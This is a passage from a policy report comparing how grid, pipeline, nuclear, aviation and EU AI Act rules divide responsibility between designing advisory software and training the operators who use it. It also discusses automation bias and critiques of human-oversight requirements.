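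The defence explains why NERC does not regulate vendors, but NERC can regulate how utilities use vendors' products and has already done so. Every reliability coordinator, transmission operator and balancing authority must have a software alarm monitor, whoever supplies it. NERC asked for 18 months before the two quality standards took effect, partly so that companies could upgrade their monitoring systems. A transmission operator that buys its real-time assessment from another company must still have criteria for the quality of the analysis.

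The drafting team also recognised that a utility may be unable to fix bad data from a third party, so it let the utility choose among steps within its power, such as notifying the supplier, switching to another source or entering the value by hand. A rule on advisory tools could similarly require a utility to set criteria for the quality of a tool's advice, show that quality to the operator, and decide in advance what to do when the vendor supplies no information about quality. In that case, the utility might limit the tool to low-stakes decisions or require a separate power-flow study before anyone acts on its advice.

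There are sensible objections to writing such a rule soon. Methods for estimating a model's confidence are still changing, and a standard that named one could hold utilities to it after better ones appeared. FERC made this point in 2007, when it told NERC to specify capabilities rather than products. A small utility has little influence over its supplier and might respond to a strict rule by giving up a tool that prevents more errors than it causes. But a utility could satisfy a vague rule with an indicator that is always green.

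Another obstacle is that industry stakeholders have to approve a standard by ballot before NERC's board can adopt it, so utilities have a say in rules that will cost them money. A training requirement builds on programmes they already run, while a requirement on tools could force them to reopen contracts. This may explain the emphasis on training better than the limits of NERC's authority do, although the two quality standards did pass.

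FERC can break a deadlock by ordering NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject, but the process can be slow. NERC's quality standards took effect 11 years after FERC's 2007 order on tools. Drafting began in August 2015, and the standards took effect 32 months later, in April 2018. At that pace, a standard on advisory tools would take effect in about August 2029 if drafting began in December 2026. Until such a standard takes effect, the information a tool gives its operators will depend largely on what each utility asks for when it signs a contract.

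## How other regulators divide the work between design and training

NERC's standards set detailed requirements for how utilities train their operators, but few for the software that advises them. Regulators of pipelines, nuclear plants and aircraft, and the European Union's AI Act, also require trained staff, but all four set some requirements for the tools as well. They differ in who must meet those requirements and what happens when nobody can.

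| Regime | Who must fix the tool | Who must train the user | If the tool cannot be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pipelines | The pipeline company, when it adds, expands or replaces a control system | The pipeline company | The company can show that part of the display standard is impractical and go without it |
| US nuclear plants | The applicant, before the regulator approves the plant or the change | The plant's owner | The regulator can refuse approval |
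| Transport aircraft | The manufacturer, before certification | The airline | The regulator can refuse certification |
| EU, high-risk AI | The provider, before sale | Mainly the organisation that uses the tool | The provider may not sell it, and a user who finds it dangerous must suspend it |

### The accidents behind the pipeline rule

Pipeline controllers monitor pressures and flows from a remote room, using the same kind of SCADA system as grid operators. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them. Its report *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) examined 13 accidents between 1992 and 2004 on pipelines carrying hazardous liquids such as crude oil. It found that some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident worse in ten of them, and that the main problem was delay between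 recognising a leak and acting on it.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), the letter that followed the study, describes a 1996 leak near Gramercy, Louisiana. An alarm indicating that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another. The controller did not read it completely and misinterpreted it. An hour later, a similar alarm appeared on its own, and the controller responded. The company's system had been producing 150 to 200 leak alarms a day, which a later review cut to 60. These errors came from too many false alarms, so they are nearly the opposite of complacency, but the remedy that reduced the alarms was still a change to the tool.

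The letter also contains a warning about omission errors. Of 28 pipeline systems that had leaks of more than 50,000 gallons, 16 had leak-detection software, and the software was first to detect the leak in only six. In the other ten, a controller who took the absence of an alarm to mean that the pipe was sound could have lost valuable time.

NTSB addressed both design and training. Its investigators had seen cluttered screens, poor contrast and colours that colour-blind controllers could not tell apart. They had also found that only 23 of 91 control centres had a simulator, although controllers who learn on the job rarely see a leak while they are learning. NTSB cited the 2003 blackout, when grid operators who had also learned on the job were unprepared. It recommended a display standard, regular reviews of alarms, and practice in recognising leaks on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise.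 In 2006 Congress ordered the pipeline regulator to put all three into effect. Pipeline companies therefore received display and training duties in a single rule, whereas NERC's standards on tool quality came about 11 years after its first training standard.

### What pipeline companies have to fix

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) requires liquid pipeline companies to follow the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for SCADA displays whenever they add, expand or replace a SCADA system, according to the eCFR's *Control room management* as it stood in August 2026. A company can skip provisions that it shows are not practical for its system. A parallel rule for gas pipelines adopts only part of the recommended practice, including its sections on human factors and consistency, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Control Room Management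 Regulations Require Structured Management Approach* (2010).

PHMSA had proposed applying the practice to existing screens too, but companies objected that their controllers had already trained on them. In *Pipeline Safety* (2009), which announced the final rule, PHMSA agreed that the change would have little safety benefit because "controllers have already been trained and are experienced in using existing displays". This is the clearest official statement in the four regimes that training can substitute for a better display. Earlier in the document, however, PHMSA warned that poorly displayed data can confuse even extensively trained controllers.

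PHMSA's second, better reason was that changing a familiar screen means retraining everyone who uses it, and that controllers may confuse the old layout with the new one. This is a good argument for leaving symbols and colours alone, but it does not apply to adding information the screen lacks, such as an uncertainty band.

The exemption ends when a company changes its screens. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), which is non-binding guidance, explains that a change to symbols, colours or anything else that affects how the controller works with the system triggers the display standard, but a larger hard drive does not. If a company expands or replaces a system and cannot comply at once, PHMSA expects it to document why and give a justified timeline for full compliance. A utility that trains its operators as a stopgap could keep the same kind of record.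 The weakness of this approach is that a company does not have to write one if it leaves its screens unchanged.

PHMSA also regulates the data behind the screen. When a company adds or moves field equipment, or changes equipment or displays in a way that affects safety, it has to check every affected point on the screen against the actual device, not just a sample. On the grid, the same kind of check would catch a network model that wrongly shows a line in service.

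Companies must also have a plan for managing alarms. Every month they must identify safety-related points with inhibited alarms, false alarms, or readings overridden by hand for too long. At least once a year they must review how much activity reaches each controller, to make sure controllers have time to analyse alarms and react. NERC's standards on training and data quality have no equivalent to this annual review.

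The final rule is weaker on omission errors than the proposal. PHMSA had wanted weekly alarm reviews to include events that should have set off an alarm but didn't. Companies called the reviews burdensome, and PHMSA dropped them, along with a duty to review near misses. A company now has to look for alarms that misfire, but it has no regular duty to search its records for alarms that never sounded. That search is one of the few ways to learn what a tool misses before an accident happens.

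The rule requires companies to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or tabletop exercises, and to give them a working knowledge of the pipeline. If a company finds that control room actions contributed to a reportable accident, it must correct any deficiencies in the SCADA system's configuration or performance where necessary, and add the lessons to its training. Retraining alone would therefore not satisfy the rule if a misleading screen had contributed to the accident.

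The rule does not require a tool to show how certain its output is. PHMSA says that its rules can apply to special applications such as leak detection, and that the information these applications exchange should be consistent with the SCADA displays. A leak-detection program could meet that expectation without showing the controller how often it is wrong.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the control room before a new plant operates, and again when an owner needs a licence amendment for a change. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) divides the review into twelve elements. Interface design and training are two of them. The others include staffing, procedures, testing of the finished design and monitoring of people's performance afterwards.

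An applicant starts from the plant's safety goals, works out the functions needed to meet them, and assigns each function to people or to automatic systems. It then breaks the human functions into tasks and identifies the alarms, displays and controls that each task requires. It uses the results to develop the interface, the procedures and the training.

NERC's training standard also starts from a list of tasks, but a utility uses the list only to decide what to teach. If the list included "evaluate switching recommendations", an analysis like the NRC's would also identify what a person needs to know to do that, which would surely include how reliable the recommendation is and what it depends on. If the tool displayed neither, the analysis would record a design gap before anyone wrote a course.

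NUREG-0711 is guidance for the NRC's reviewers and does not bind applicants. The binding regulation behind it requires applicants to provide a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles before they commit to building the panels. This timing is sensible because a flaw costs least to fix on paper. NUREG-0711 also has separate criteria for how applicants resolve discrepancies found in testing.

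Practice can fall short of this. According to an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, many nuclear engineering organisations leave interface problems until late in development. By then a change usually costs too much, and they try to fix unusable designs "with even more expensive training". If that is right, reviewing design and training together cannot stop training from being used in place of better design when the review comes after the important decisions. One trade article does not show how common the problem is. But utilities buying grid software face the same pressure, since an uncertainty display costs much more to add after installation than to request before the contract.

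The review model predates today's AI tools. In April 2025, the NRC's web page *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* still listed the November 2012 revision as the latest. The review model's method could work for a machine-learning adviser, because a task analysis does not depend on how the software works.

NRC research on more automated control rooms points to both remedies. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, ran two simulator studies of emergency procedures in which participants worked as reactor operators in three-person crews. They compared automation that acts only with the operator's consent and automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it for simpler tasks. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between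 the two, but their prior trust predicted how they used the automation. Watkins and colleagues suggest that differences among operators, such as whether they expect automation to be perfect, could guide either training or changes to the interface, but they did not test which would work better.

### Transport aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and airlines train pilots under programmes that it approves. Since 2013, the FAA's rule on equipment for flight crews, 14 CFR 25.1302, has required manufacturers to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can use it safely for its intended tasks. The equipment must present clear and unambiguous information, behave predictably and allow the crew to intervene.

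A manufacturer may therefore assume that pilots are trained, but not that they never make mistakes. The rule also requires equipment, as far as practicable, to help crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. Professional pilots have shown automation bias, so those errors should include following a wrong recommendation. A similar rule for grid software would require developers to explain what happens when an operator accepts a bad switching plan, for instance whether a separate power-flow study would block it.

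The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a design depends on a human response that nobody has tested properly. Boeing applied to certify the aircraft in 2012, before the crew-equipment rule took effect. Its software could push the nose down automatically based on data from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and apply an existing procedure, but the pilots' manual did not describe the software. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

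In a 2019 report, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement without the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the several alerts that the failure set off and that the crews of the crashed aircraft had to handle. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, it required both a redesign, in which the software compares readings from two sensors, and simulator training for pilots.

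The comparison only partly applies to an advisory tool, because the 737 software acted by itself and the crews were fighting it rather than following its advice. But a utility makes the same assumption as Boeing whenever it approves a tool on the grounds that a trained operator will catch its mistakes. TenneT's trials of GridOptions did not include a case of poor advice either, and adding one would cost very little compared with a certification programme.

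### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates software according to its use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. A grid company that builds its own tool can be both.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight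 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A provider may not market a high-risk system that fails these requirements. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This regime has the firmest rule of the four for a tool that nobody can fix, because training the staff would not excuse continued use. But a display without a confidence figure may not look like a risk to anyone until an operator acts on bad advice.

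The Act covers electricity only in part. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A program that warns of overloads and recommends how to relieve them therefore probably qualifies, but a demand or wind forecast probably does not, even though operators use it to decide how much reserve to hold. No court has settled either interpretation.

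Some systems on the high-risk list are also exempt if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk. The exemption can cover a tool that is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway it, and that nobody reviews the provider's judgement beforehand. The trial by Buçinca and colleagues supports the first objection, since people often took wrong advice even with designs meant to make them think first.

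The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply. The Act as adopted also exempts most high-risk systems already in service until their design changes significantly, much as PHMSA exempts existing screens.

### Whether awareness is enough

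The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names. To overcome the bias, an earlier European Parliament opinion had called for safety by design and for oversight based on appropriate training. The final text requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

Their first criticism is that making operators aware of automation bias addresses few of its causes. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, accountability, the interface and how the organisation arranges work. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest, and the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. A provider could read its duty as a requirement to notify, and add a paragraph to the manual. A tired operator handling three overloads may remember that paragraph and still not have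 time to check the system's output.

The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias helps only a little. Skitka's lesson on the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A paragraph in a manual is weaker than that lesson and closer to the bare warning that had so little effect on the Berlin students.

The second criticism is that awareness is hard to enforce because it is a state of mind. One accepted recommendation doesn't show whether the person who accepted it was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what the overseers had learned about the bias or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Often nobody can say what the right decision would have been, for example when software selects candidates for job interviews.

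Grid operators can more easily establish whether advice was wrong, because an engineer can rerun the day with the actual flows and see whether a switching plan would have overloaded a line. Proving automation bias also requires showing that the operator didn't check the advice properly. This is harder, because an operator who approved a bad plan may have checked it carefully against data that contained no sign of the error. Several dozen decisions, some of them staged, would provide much better evidence than one.

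Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a duty aimed only at over-reliance could push providers to encourage the opposite mistake, rejecting sound advice. They read the Act as more tolerant of people who wrongly reject advice than of people who wrongly follow it. That preference is reasonable for a switching plan that could black out a city, but less reasonable for routine advice, because vigilant people also reject sound advice, as the intensive care doctors did.

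They propose that the technical standards that will add detail to the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers and ideally deployers have to keep up with it. A standard could then include particular measures, such as a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They regard testing each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard but doubt that European lawmakers would make it compulsory for every high-risk system. Testing would cost much less in a control room that already has a simulator than in most of the settings the Act covers.

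### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more radical objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to algorithms when they should not and override them badly. Green also argued that the policies cause harm by reassuring the public, letting agencies adopt flawed tools they could not otherwise defend, and leaving the person at the screen to take the blame. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

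The experiments partly support the premise, and a utility that says "the operator always decides" offers the reassurance that worries Green. But the intensive care doctors and the West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received. Green was also writing about government decisions such as sentencing and welfare benefits, where the algorithm's errors may never come to light. A grid tool's errors show up in meter readings, and people were running the grid long before anyone needed them to legitimise an algorithm.

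Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement means nothing unless someone assesses whether the oversight measures work. On this reading, a provider would need the kind of evidence that Green wants, and lawmakers would not have to give up on human oversight. Giving it up also has drawbacks, because a fully automated system has no operator to notice what the software missed.

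The reply succeeds only if regulators adopt the strict reading. The operator in the base case, who stops 24 of 50 wrong recommendations, would satisfy a rule that requires a trained person who knows about automation bias, but not one that requires effective oversight, unless the regulator accepted catching fewer than half of the errors. Green's objection is therefore strong against rules that rely only on the operator's awareness of the bias, and weaker where the tool must also meet requirements, as in a nuclear control room or a cockpit.
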